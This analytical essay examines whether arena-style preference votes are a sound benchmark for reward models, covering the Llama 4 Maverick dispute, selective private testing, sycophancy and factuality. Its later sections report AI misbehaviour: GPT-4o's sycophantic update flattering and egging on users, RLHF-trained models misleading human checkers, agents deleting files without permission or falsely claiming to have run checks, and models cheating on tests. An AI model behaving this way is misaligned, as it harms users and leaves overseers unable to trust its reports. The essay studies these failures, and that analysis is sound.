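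LMSYS hoped to run randomized trials. Researchers could show some voters an answer with bullet points and others the same text in plain paragraphs, so that any difference in votes had to come from the layout. Length is harder to vary, since adding words means adding either padding or information. Even a perfect trial would only measure how many votes bullet points win. Showing whether readers are right to like them would take other evidence, such as whether people remember more or make fewer mistakes after reading the bulleted version.

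### Separate ratings for separate preferences

Researchers can rate models on each preference separately instead of settling on one adjustment. *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025) did this and found that the order of the models depended on the preference. GPT-4 led overall but came third for conciseness, so someone who wants brief answers might do better with one of the two models ahead of it.

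Style control estimates which model would win if both answers were equally long, so it can't be used to rate models for conciseness, where a model gets credit for being brief.

### What this means for testing reward models

A reward model that scores long, formatted answers higher may match the raw ranking partly because voters also prefer such answers. Suppose its scores give Claude Opus 5 a 59% win rate against GPT-6.1 Sol. That matches the raw ratings exactly, but the style-controlled ratings give 52%. Measured against that figure, CHARM's mismatch degree is 0.15, about the same as Skywork-RM had for the ordinary Gemma-2-9b-it. A reward model that reproduced the raw order of the 18 leading models would order 22 pairs differently from the style-controlled ranking. Any claim that a reward model agrees with the arena therefore has to specify whether it means the raw or the style-controlled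 ranking.

The choice of ratings can also affect how a reward model is corrected. CHARM's 42% target win rate for Gemma-SimPO depends on the rating of GPT-4o-mini, whose rank fell sharply under style control in 2024. If an adjustment lowered GPT-4o-mini by 20 points more than Gemma-SimPO, the target would rise to about 45%. If it lowered Gemma-SimPO more, the target would fall, and the reward model would learn to give Gemma-SimPO's answers even lower scores.

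A reward model can agree with the style-controlled ranking and still judge badly, because the style adjustment may have removed credit for useful detail. A more informative check is to have the reward model pick the winners of a set of arena battles, then fit the style regression once to its choices and once to the human votes. If the length coefficient is 0.25 for people and 0.40 for the reward model, the reward model overvalues length relative to the voters, and it gives an answer one standard deviation longer about 26 more rating points than they do. This comparison doesn't require deciding whether voters are right to like long answers.

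A reward model that matches voters' taste in style may or may not recognize good content. *Style Outweighs Substance* tested language models as judges and found that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment. A reward model would need a similar test on answers with known errors, because neither arena ranking, with or without style control, measures whether the winning answer was true.

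## Llama 4 Maverick and private testing: when developers optimize for the ranking

A developer who knows that arena voters like long, cheerful, well-formatted answers can train a chatbot to write them. In April 2025, Meta entered a version of its new chatbot, Llama 4 Maverick, that it had tuned for conversation. That version ranked second, while the one Meta released to the public ranked 32nd.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the launch, and argued that the arena's practices favored a few large companies. The arena's operators disputed much of this but promised to change some of their rules. The dispute matters for reward models because checking a reward model against arena ratings assumes that the ratings are right.

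### Two versions of Maverick

Meta announced Maverick on 5 April 2025. The announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), gives an arena rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", which was a different model from the one people could download. Only Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro ranked above the experimental version. According to a report by The Verge, reprinted in the AI Incident Database, Meta's fine print said that it had optimized this version "for conversationality".

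LMArena, as the arena was then called, soon released more than 2,000 battles with their prompts, answers and votes. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) describes the answers from the experimental version of Maverick in these battles as long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoji. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* reports that the released model lacked this style. Under style control the experimental version fell only from second place to fifth, so length and formatting don't explain all of its success. Its friendly tone, which style control does not adjust for, may also have helped.

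LMArena then added the released model, which ranked 32nd on 12 April, below older models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, AI News reports. The Decoder points out that the rating differences between models were often marginal, so the drop of thirty places may make the difference in ratings look larger than it was. The released Maverick did fairly well on tests that don't rely on voters. It ranked 15th of 101 models at its release on Epoch AI's *Llama 4 Maverick* page, which combines results from many benchmarks.

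In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted its policy the way it expected developers to, and should have made clear that the model was customized to appeal to human voters. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company experiments with all kinds of custom variants, and that this one also performed well on the arena. Ahmad Al-Dahle, Meta's head of generative AI, denied a separate allegation that Meta had trained Llama 4 on test questions. He said users had reported uneven quality because services were still setting up the models.

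Voters preferred the experimental version's answers, and nothing suggests that their votes were fake, so 1417 was a fair rating for that version on the arena's prompts. It was a mistake to treat that number as a rating of the model that people could download.

### Testing 27 variants and publishing one

Singh and colleagues are mainly from Cohere, whose models compete on the arena, and from several universities and research institutes. They combined records of about two million battles, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

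To find out who was testing unreleased models under codenames, the researchers collected about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025, along with the models' answers about their own identity. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and one to the startup Reka. Another 16 on the arena's vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. These attributions aren't certain, because chatbots sometimes misidentify their maker. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* does not dispute the count, however.

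LMArena published ratings only for models that the public could use. A developer could therefore test many variants, release the one that voters liked best and leave the others' ratings unpublished. Singh and colleagues call this an undisclosed policy that benefited a few preferred companies. They found no privately tested models from academic laboratories.

LMArena answered that its testing rules had been public since March 2024 and that any provider could submit as many variants as the system had room for. It had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI, though at least four of the nine were part of the study itself. LMArena also promised to state explicitly that providers may test several variants, which implies that its existing rules had not made this clear.

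### How much selection inflates a rating

A developer who publishes the highest of several ratings tends to pick a lucky variant, just as one who shortlists variants with AutoEval does. If N variants are equally good and the random errors in their ratings are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the published rating is too high on average by

inflation = c_N · σ

where c_N is the average of the largest of N draws from a standard normal distribution. It is 1.54 for 10 variants, 2.00 for 27 and 2.25 for 50. With 27 variants and a standard error of 5 points, the inflation is 10 points. That is worth only a 51.4% win rate, but it is two thirds of the gap between first and tenth place in September 2026.

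LMArena estimates that scores inflate by about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the formula, this implies a standard error of 4.9 points, which is about right for that many votes if some are ties. Simulations by Singh and colleagues gave much larger gains, but their figures are inconsistent. They report about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 variants in another.

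LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of the simulated ratings arbitrarily. That is a fair criticism of the numbers, but it doesn't dispose of the argument. The simulated variants differed in true strength, whereas the 10-point calculation assumes that they don't. If true ratings vary between variants with a standard deviation of τ, the best measured rating exceeds the average variant's by

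c_N · √(τ² + σ²)

and the fraction of this lead that comes from luck is σ²/(τ² + σ²). For 27 variants and a standard error of 5 points:

| Standard deviation of true ratings (τ) | Lead over the average variant | Real part | Luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 10 points | 22 | 18 | 4 |
| 20 points | 41 | 39 | 2 |

When the variants differ more, less of the lead is luck and the developer gains more from testing. LMArena says that any sizable boost must come from substantial improvements to the model, and that helping developers find their best one is good. This is right if the best model is the one arena visitors prefer. A developer who chooses among 27 variants by these visitors' votes will also tend to choose the one that best suits their tastes, whether or not it is more useful to anyone else.

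Cohere tested the selection effect on the real arena. It submitted the same small model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice under different names, and the copies received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied that the confidence intervals overlap, so the difference is noise. That is correct, but a developer who publishes the copy rated 1069 benefits from the noise. The intervals extend about 20 points to either side, which implies a standard error of about 11 points. With errors that large, the best of 27 identical copies would be overrated by about 22 points.

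Cohere also submitted two different versions of a larger model, Aya-Vision-32B. They received ratings of 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. This gap is a little over twice its standard error, so voters probably did prefer the higher-rated version.

Besides real differences between variants, other factors reduce the 10-point inflation. A developer may choose partly on price, speed or its own tests, which makes it less likely to pick the luckiest variant. Some errors also affect all the variants alike, so they give none an advantage over the others. For example, if all the variants face an opponent that the arena has underrated, all their ratings will be too low.

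New votes help most, because they didn't affect which variant the developer chose. If the arena pools a model's 3,000 test votes with 3,000 new ones, an inflation of 10 points falls to about 5, and discarding the test votes removes it entirely.

LMArena had been publishing a rating once a model had 2,000 votes, counted from the start of testing. It now planned to mark a rating "provisional" until the model had 2,000 further votes after its release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. A developer that tested ten equally good variants, each with a standard error of 5 points, and chose the top scorer would still inflate its rating by about 8 points without getting the label. Singh and colleagues had asked for stricter rules, such as limiting developers to three variants at a time and permanently publishing every score, including those of private variants, but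 LMArena promised neither in its reply.

### Unequal shares of the data

Battles give developers data as well as ratings. A company that runs its own model receives every prompt the arena sends it. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers may have to rely on public data or ask LMArena for 20% of their models' battles.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the arena's data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Another 41 fully open-source models received 8.9%. A company's share grows when it tests private variants and when the arena selects its models for more battles. On some days a single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in 34% of all battles, while no model from Reka ever exceeded 3.3%.

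LMArena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also put the share of open models at 40.9% and accused the researchers of leaving out open-weight models such as Llama. The study's figures for open-weight and open-source models add up to 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure, so the disagreement is mainly about which models to call "open".

To find out what the data is worth, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters. Arena data made up none, 30% or 70% of the training examples, and the rest came from Cohere's usual mixture. GPT-4o then compared the copies' answers with those of Llama-3.1-8B on Arena-Hard:

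| Share of arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose by 112% in relative terms, while scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell slightly. The researchers conclude that access to arena data lets developers overfit to the arena.

LMArena objected that no person voted in this experiment, so it can't show a 112% gain on the arena itself. The objection applies to the size of the gain, since language models used as judges often exaggerate the difference between chatbots. But it seems unlikely that the improvement would disappear entirely if people judged the answers instead of GPT-4o.

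"Overfitting" may also be too strong a word, because training on real requests should make a chatbot better at answering them, and a multiple-choice test would hardly measure that improvement. Votes on requests collected outside the arena could show whether the copies had become more helpful in general. Some of the advantage may come from seeing the same questions again, since 7.3% of the prompts Cohere received in December 2024 were repeated word for word the next month.

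### Retired models keep old ratings

Singh and colleagues counted 205 public models, out of 243, that had almost stopped appearing in battles, although the arena's code listed only 47 as retired. These included about 88% of open-weight models, 89% of open-source models and 80% of proprietary ones. In response, LMArena promised to mark retired models and explain more clearly how it chooses them.

Retiring models does harm mainly because the kinds of questions visitors ask change over time. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, so a model that was good at Russian but retired in 2023 could not benefit from the increase.

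Singh and colleagues simulated the problem with four models and two kinds of task. Model B beat model D 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% of the time on the second. If we ignore ties and the other two models, D would finish 382 points below B if it retired while visitors brought only the first task. If it stayed until both tasks were equally common, it would win 45% of its battles and finish 35 points behind. In the full simulation, retiring D halfway through also changed the order of the remaining models. A reward model's scores for an old chatbot's answers to current prompts may therefore differ from the chatbot's rating and still match human preferences, because the rating reflects older prompts.

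### Two votes can change first place

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, asked how many votes someone would have to remove to change the top of a ranking. Trying every combination would take far too long, so they estimated how much each vote affects the gap between two models, removed the most influential votes and refitted the ratings. They report only changes that the exact refit confirmed, but the method can miss cases where removing even fewer votes would change the top.

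Removing two votes from a public set of 57,477 arena votes was enough to swap the top two models, both versions of GPT-4. In those two votes, the same GPT-4 version had lost to small models ranked 43rd and 45th. Removing three votes changed which models were in the top five.

Surprising results affect a rating the most because each vote changes it in proportion to the difference between the actual result and the predicted one. A model should beat an opponent rated 300 points lower 85% of the time, so a loss changes its rating much more than a win does. Even so, one such loss among 10,000 battles lowers the rating by less than a tenth of a point, which means two votes can decide first place only if the leading models are almost exactly tied.

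Other data sets took more votes to change:

| Data set | Votes or games removed to change first place | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.02% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.09% |
| Webdev Arena | 18 of 10,501 | 0.17% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

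Huang and colleagues suggest that MT-Bench was the most stable because experts judged answers to carefully designed questions. It also included only six models, so a clear winner was more likely. Rankings based on basketball results are nearly as fragile as those based on arena votes, which suggests that careless voters aren't the main cause of the fragility.

These are worst cases, since removing two votes at random would almost never change the ranking. The gap between the experimental and released versions of Maverick was also far too large for a few votes to explain. Researchers have also studied deliberate vote manipulation and ways to defend against it.

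### Arena's customers

Arena's customers include the AI laboratories it ranks, as well as other businesses. The company reported annualized revenue above $30 million in December 2025, and the figure had reached $100 million by June 2026. Constantin notes that this income depends on how much customers use the service and does not recur automatically. In October 2026, investors put another $200 million into the company at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短 10 个月几乎翻倍，AI 模型评测平台 Arena 估值升至 31 亿美元*.

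The company responds to doubts about its independence by saying that it is neutral. PYMNTS's *Chatbot Arena Raises $100 Million for Platform That Compares AI Models* (2025) reports that the company promised a "neutral, open, community-driven platform" when it raised its first $100 million in May 2025. In its October 2026 announcement, the company argued that the world needs a neutral third party to test AI and said it was taking on this role. It also points to its open-source methods, which let outsiders check how it turns votes into ratings.

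There is no evidence that Arena changes ratings for paying customers. But even an impartial ranking can favor them indirectly, because they buy detailed analyses of what Arena users like. They can use these to improve their models in general or to win more votes, and the ranking doesn't show which they did.

### When the reward model may be right

A reward model can therefore disagree with an arena rating because the rating belongs to a different version of the model. Suppose a developer's experimental version is rated 60 points above an opponent, which gives it an Elo-derived win rate of 59%. The released version would be rated 40 points below the same opponent and win 44% of the time, but the arena hasn't tested it yet. A researcher scores the released version's answers with a reward model, gets a win rate of 44%, and compares it with the 59% from the published rating. The mismatch degree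 is 0.24, although the reward model's win rate is correct. Using CHARM to correct the reward model would train it to overrate the released version.

Selecting among variants can also make a rating wrong by about 10 points, but this changes a win rate by less than 2 percentage points. The effect is too small to explain large errors, such as Skywork-RM overrating Gemma-SimPO by 287 points.

The result is harder to interpret when a reward model scores the experimental version's own answers lower than voters did. The reward model may have been trained on the judgments of annotators who valued accuracy over charm, in which case its scores could be a better guide for someone who needs a chatbot for work. It may also predict people's preferences poorly. Agreement with the high rating isn't conclusive either, because a reward model trained on arena votes could reproduce the voters' taste.

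Researchers can use the Maverick battles that LMArena released to study disagreements between a reward model and voters. They can score the same answers that people voted on, which avoids confusing different versions of Maverick, and select the battles in which the losing answer got the higher score. Experts who don't know which answer won could then check both for errors. If the answers the reward model scored higher turn out to be more accurate, raising its agreement with arena votes would make it a worse judge of accuracy.

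## GPT-4o's sycophantic update: when user approval and good behavior come apart

In April 2025, the month of the Maverick dispute, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. Users had liked the update in tests, but it made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered people and endorsed their ideas and moods even when a good adviser would have disagreed.

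The approval in this case came from ChatGPT users, not arena voters. But both groups judge an answer quickly, just after reading it, and a reward model that predicted such judgments perfectly could still have favored the sycophantic version.

### How several promising changes made a bad update

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short post from 29 April, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published three days later, gives the details.

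OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals. These measure whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, the company's written description of how its models should behave. The weight given to each signal affects how the final model behaves.

The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also included fresher training data and changes to the chatbot's memory. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

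An invented example shows how this can happen. A user shows ChatGPT a weak business plan. The primary signal gives a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while the thumbs signal gives them 0.4 and 0.9. The total depends on how much weight the thumbs signal gets:

| Weight of the thumbs signal | Candid answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

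If two changes each raise the weight by ten points, the candid answer still scores higher with either change alone, but training starts to push the model toward flattery when both are made.

### Why the tests looked good

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests, including tests of behavior. The results were generally good, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI also gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test. Such tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the results suggested that users liked the update.

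The A/B test was unlikely to expose the problem because it measured the same kind of approval that training had rewarded. Anthropic's check, which used two reward models each trained on half of the same data, had a similar limitation.

Averages can also hide rare failures. Suppose an update wins 54% of comparisons on everyday requests, which make up 98% of conversations, but only 20% in the other 2%, where the user is distressed or about to do something rash. Its overall win rate is about 53%, which looks like a modest success. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so a problem that affected 1% of them would have reached five million people. Splitting the results by type of conversation would reveal the failure only if the users at risk disliked the answers, and some may have been grateful for them.

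OpenAI's expert testers, who talk to each new model before launch, came closest to noticing the sycophancy. Some reported that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but they were more worried about changes in tone and style. They didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI chose to rely on favorable numbers from users over the testers' vague unease, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

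The update reached all users on Friday 25 April, and by Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. Besides flattering people, the chatbot was validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt on Sunday night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

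### Approval too early, or approval of the wrong thing

Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophantic models as exploiting quirks in the people who evaluate them, so that their answers look preferable without being better. This resembles over-optimization, except that people take the place of the flawed reward model. Anthropic's crowdworkers had exposed inflated reward model scores, but the users in OpenAI's A/B test did approve of the updated model, so comparing scores with human preferences would not have revealed the problem.

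One explanation is that OpenAI measured approval too early. A user may enjoy being told that their business plan is brilliant, then feel differently after a month of losses. OpenAI took roughly this view in its first post, where it wrote that it had not fully accounted for how people's use of ChatGPT evolves over time and promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

Waiting longer won't help if people continue to like what harms them. Someone who is angry with a relative may be just as pleased after fifty conversations as after one with a chatbot that takes their side. In its second post, OpenAI went further and put good behavior above users' approval. It committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or a bad personality, even when A/B results look good. It also planned to add sycophancy tests to its release process and give its expert testers more say.

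### How a thumbs-up differs from a vote

Arena voters also judge advice before anyone has acted on it. For example, a visitor who asks for a reply to a colleague's rude email votes before the colleague has read the reply.

A thumbs-up applies to a single answer, so the user may never learn what a franker one would have said. In an arena battle, the voter sees the flattering answer next to another model's answer, which may make the flattery easier to notice but may also make it more attractive. OpenAI's A/B tests include side-by-side preferences, which are similar to arena votes, and the overall results still looked good.

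An arena visitor also doesn't know which model is answering, while a ChatGPT user may have confided in the same chatbot for months. OpenAI found that memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, although it had no evidence of a broad effect. It also says that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they did a year earlier. People probably seek such advice less often on a public testing site, so the arena may understate how harmful a sycophantic model can be.

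LMArena found that a cheerful tone wins votes, but this is only indirect evidence about sycophancy, because a cheerful answer can still disagree with the user. A measure of positive tone would also miss a gloomy answer that agrees too readily, such as one that deepens a user's despair by confirming it.

### When people approve of wrong answers

Sycophancy is hard to score because people disagree about what makes a good answer to a personal question. The gap between approval and quality is easier to measure on questions with known answers. Wen and colleagues measured this gap in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (September 2024). They trained chatbots with RLHF on two tasks, answering questions about long texts and solving programming problems. People had three to ten minutes to decide whether an answer was correct, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the known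 solutions.

After training, the chatbots were better at convincing people but no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted as correct rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. The researchers had not asked for deception, but training had rewarded answers that looked right, and it is often easier to make a wrong answer look right than to find the correct one. The time limit matters because people might have caught more of the errors with an hour to spare, though few people spend that long checking a chatbot's answer.

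In July 2026, Arena looked for a similar gap in its own battles. Its software broke answers into single factual claims and kept those that a web search could settle. "The current US president is 82 years old" would count, but an opinion about the president would not. Automated search agents then estimated the probability that each claim was true, and Arena calibrated these estimates against already verified facts. The agents checked more than two million claims from about 170,000 battles.

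About 87% of the claims in ordinary text battles were true. Answers contained five checkable claims on average, and if errors were independent, about half of the answers with five claims would contain at least one false claim. On the search leaderboard, where models can look things up, 89% of claims were true, but answers contained nearly twice as many. Under the same assumption, an answer with ten claims would have about a 69% chance of containing at least one error. Real errors probably cluster in fewer answers, because one misunderstanding can produce several false claims.

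For each sampled battle, Arena compared the two answers' average truth probabilities and fitted ratings to the results. Models that people preferred were only slightly more factual. Most of the top models in the vote ranking lose points as factual accuracy gets more weight. OpenAI's GPT and the Grok models rise or stay level, while Claude and Gemini models fall or stay level. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, which was in the top ten by votes in early September, drops sharply.

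The weak correlation was measured across whole models, so it doesn't show that voters ignore the truth, or how often they picked the less accurate of two answers. Cautious answers also tend to score better on the factuality measure. If one answer makes ten claims, nine of them true, and another makes two, both true, the shorter answer scores higher, although the longer one contains more than four times as many true claims. A refusal contains no false claims. Voters may have good reason to prefer the longer answer if its one false claim isn't important.

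### Mixing votes and facts

Arena now offers an optional ranking that combines the two measures by minimizing

loss = (1 − w) · loss_votes + w · loss_facts

plus a small term that keeps the ratings from becoming extreme. Each loss is the usual Bradley-Terry loss, fitted to votes in one case and to factual comparisons in the other. The weight w is 25% by default.

With only two models, and each loss averaged over its own battles, the combined win rate is 75% of the vote share plus 25% of the factual share. A model that wins 60% of the votes but only 40% of the factual comparisons has a combined win rate of 55%, which cuts its lead from 70 rating points to 35.

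Arena states that models which aren't factual will be "essentially unable" to top this ranking, but that depends on how far ahead they are with voters. A model with 60% of the votes would lose its lead only if its factual share fell to 20%. A model with 54%, the expected win rate of first place against tenth in November 2026, would lose its lead at a factual share of 38%. Factuality can therefore easily reorder the leading models, but it has less influence where voters have a clear favorite.

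No data can determine the right value of w, the weight given to accuracy over presentation. Someone looking up the dosage of a medicine would want it near 100%, and someone writing a birthday poem would want it near 0%. A reward model trained on arena votes doesn't let anyone set w, because it learns whatever mixture of accuracy and presentation the voters happened to reward.

### Whose approval is it?

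A single rating also combines the tastes of different people. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI wrote that "a single default can't capture every preference" across its 500 million weekly users. It said it would let users choose from several default personalities.

Suppose half of all voters like encouragement and the other half like bluntness. A warm chatbot beats a blunt one in 80% of battles among the first group and in 20% among the second. Together, the two groups give each chatbot half the votes, so the chatbots get the same rating. Yet each group strongly prefers one chatbot, by the equivalent of about 240 rating points.

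Adding a bland chatbot that both groups find acceptable produces an odder result:

| Chatbot | Rating among voters who like encouragement | Rating among voters who like bluntness | Rating from all votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 1520 | 1280 | 1400 |
| Blunt | 1280 | 1520 | 1400 |
| Bland | 1460 | 1460 | 1453 |

The bland chatbot leads by 53 points, although neither group likes it best. It may be a sensible choice for a company that can offer only one chatbot, but ranking it first misrepresents what both groups want.

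The result also depends on who votes. If people who like encouragement made up 70% of voters, the warm chatbot would win 62% of its battles against the blunt one and lead it by 85 points, even though neither the chatbots nor anyone's taste had changed.

This is a problem for testing reward models, because a reward model can match the combined ratings without predicting any individual user's preferences well. If it gives the warm chatbot a 50% win rate against the blunt one, its mismatch degree is zero. But it can correctly predict only half of the votes in those battles, while a model given each voter's group could predict 80%. Training a chatbot with the first model would push the chatbot toward the bland compromise.

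Arena's user base is very large but not necessarily representative. In June 2026, Arena reported more than 10 million monthly users and over 700 million conversations. Its total of 82 million votes works out to about 12 votes for every 100 conversations, and the people who vote may have different tastes from those who don't.

Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown* offers a partial remedy. It collects votes from people who use chatbots on Scale's own platform and lets readers split the ranking by voter traits such as age, education and language. In the example above, splitting voters by taste would reveal two opposite rankings, while the combined ranking shows a tie. Splitting by age or education would help only to the extent that those traits correlate with taste. Scale's users, like Arena's, are also not a random sample of humanity.

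A difference between the two services' rankings would still be hard to interpret. Showdown's voters ask their own questions and Scale makes its own adjustments for style, so a model could rank higher there even if both groups of voters have the same tastes. To isolate the voters' influence, researchers could show both groups the same pairs of answers. If a reward model agreed with both groups, that would be better evidence that it tracks human preferences than agreement with Arena's voters alone.

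### Agents that misbehave without the user noticing

User approval is an even weaker guide to good behavior when a chatbot acts as an agent, carrying out tasks such as editing files or running code. If an agent falsely claims to have tested a program, the user may be pleased and never find out.

Arena's Alignment Index counts failures of this kind. Arena introduced it on 8 October 2026 with a comparison of 27 models across 90,000 sessions of agents working on real users' tasks. Newer models tended to score better, but even the leading ones sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks that they hadn't.

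The highest-scoring models included GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7. Two weeks later, GPT-6.1 Sol ranked only 66th on the text leaderboard by raw votes and 27th with style control. So a model can be among the best-behaved agents but not among the most popular chatbots. This is weak evidence that voters dislike good behavior, because the two rankings measure different work and voters may have disliked GPT-6.1 Sol's short or plain answers.

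Arena also ranks agents by how useful they are. Its *Coding Index* (2026) of 22 November covers 69 models and more than a million sessions. It uses signals from the sessions instead of votes, including task completion, how well the agent follows corrections, and how often users praise it or complain, so user approval still affects the ranking. Claude Opus 5.5 came second and GPT-6.1 Sol 13th, while Grok 4.7 was not in the top 15. Claude Fable 5.2 led Opus 5.5 by 107 points overall but by only 4 in task completion, so most of its lead probably came from the other signals. Arena (2026) updated the definitions behind its agent rankings on 18 November, which makes a comparison with October's Alignment Index less certain.

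Ninety thousand sessions is only about 3,300 per model. If one model deletes files without permission in one session out of 1,000 and another does so in two, Arena would expect to see about three cases from the first and seven from the second. By chance, the worse model would show fewer deletions about one time in ten. The index can therefore compare models reliably on common failures, but not on the rare ones that may do the most damage.

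Other tests of Grok produced different results from Arena's. The safety company Gray Swan measured how often models cheat by exploiting loopholes in a task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a rate of 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5. On CheatBench, a similar test from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, Grok cheated 78% of the time and Opus 5.5 11%, according to IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

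Grok 4.7 may behave well in ordinary work and badly when a test offers it an easy way to cheat. Arena's users bring tasks they want done, and most of those tasks probably contain no hidden answer key. The cheating tests also differ from each other. In Gray Swan's test, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, 0.8%. On CheatBench, the second most honest model, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, cheated 39% of the time, so any OpenAI models in that test must have cheated more often. Neither good behavior nor preference can be reduced to a single ranking, and a developer who replaced votes with one alignment score could over-optimize that score too.

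### What a preference vote can claim

Votes are still a reasonable measure of what people like. For many requests, such as a wedding toast or a weekend plan, the user is the best judge of the answer. Approval is also some evidence of quality. OpenAI still considers thumbs-down ratings useful because they usually mean that something went wrong, and in Arena's data the more popular models were slightly more factual.

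Overruling users is also risky, because their feedback is one of the few checks on a developer's idea of what is good for them. When OpenAI withdrew its update, it compared the chatbot's behavior with the Model Spec, which the company wrote. Few people would defend a chatbot that encourages rash decisions, but a company that can overrule its users could also make its chatbot lecture people who only wanted an answer.

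The people who run preference rankings can defend them without claiming that the winning answer is true or wise. Arena takes a similar position in its work on factuality, which describes votes and fact-checks as complementary signals, each incomplete on its own. Arena also defends rewarding style, and worries mainly about polished answers that hide errors.

When Arena changed its name in January 2026, it said that interactions on its site generate "signals of real-world utility". A vote shows which answer someone preferred after reading both, not whether that answer proved useful. Finding that out would require asking the same person later whether the code still worked or the advice had turned out well.
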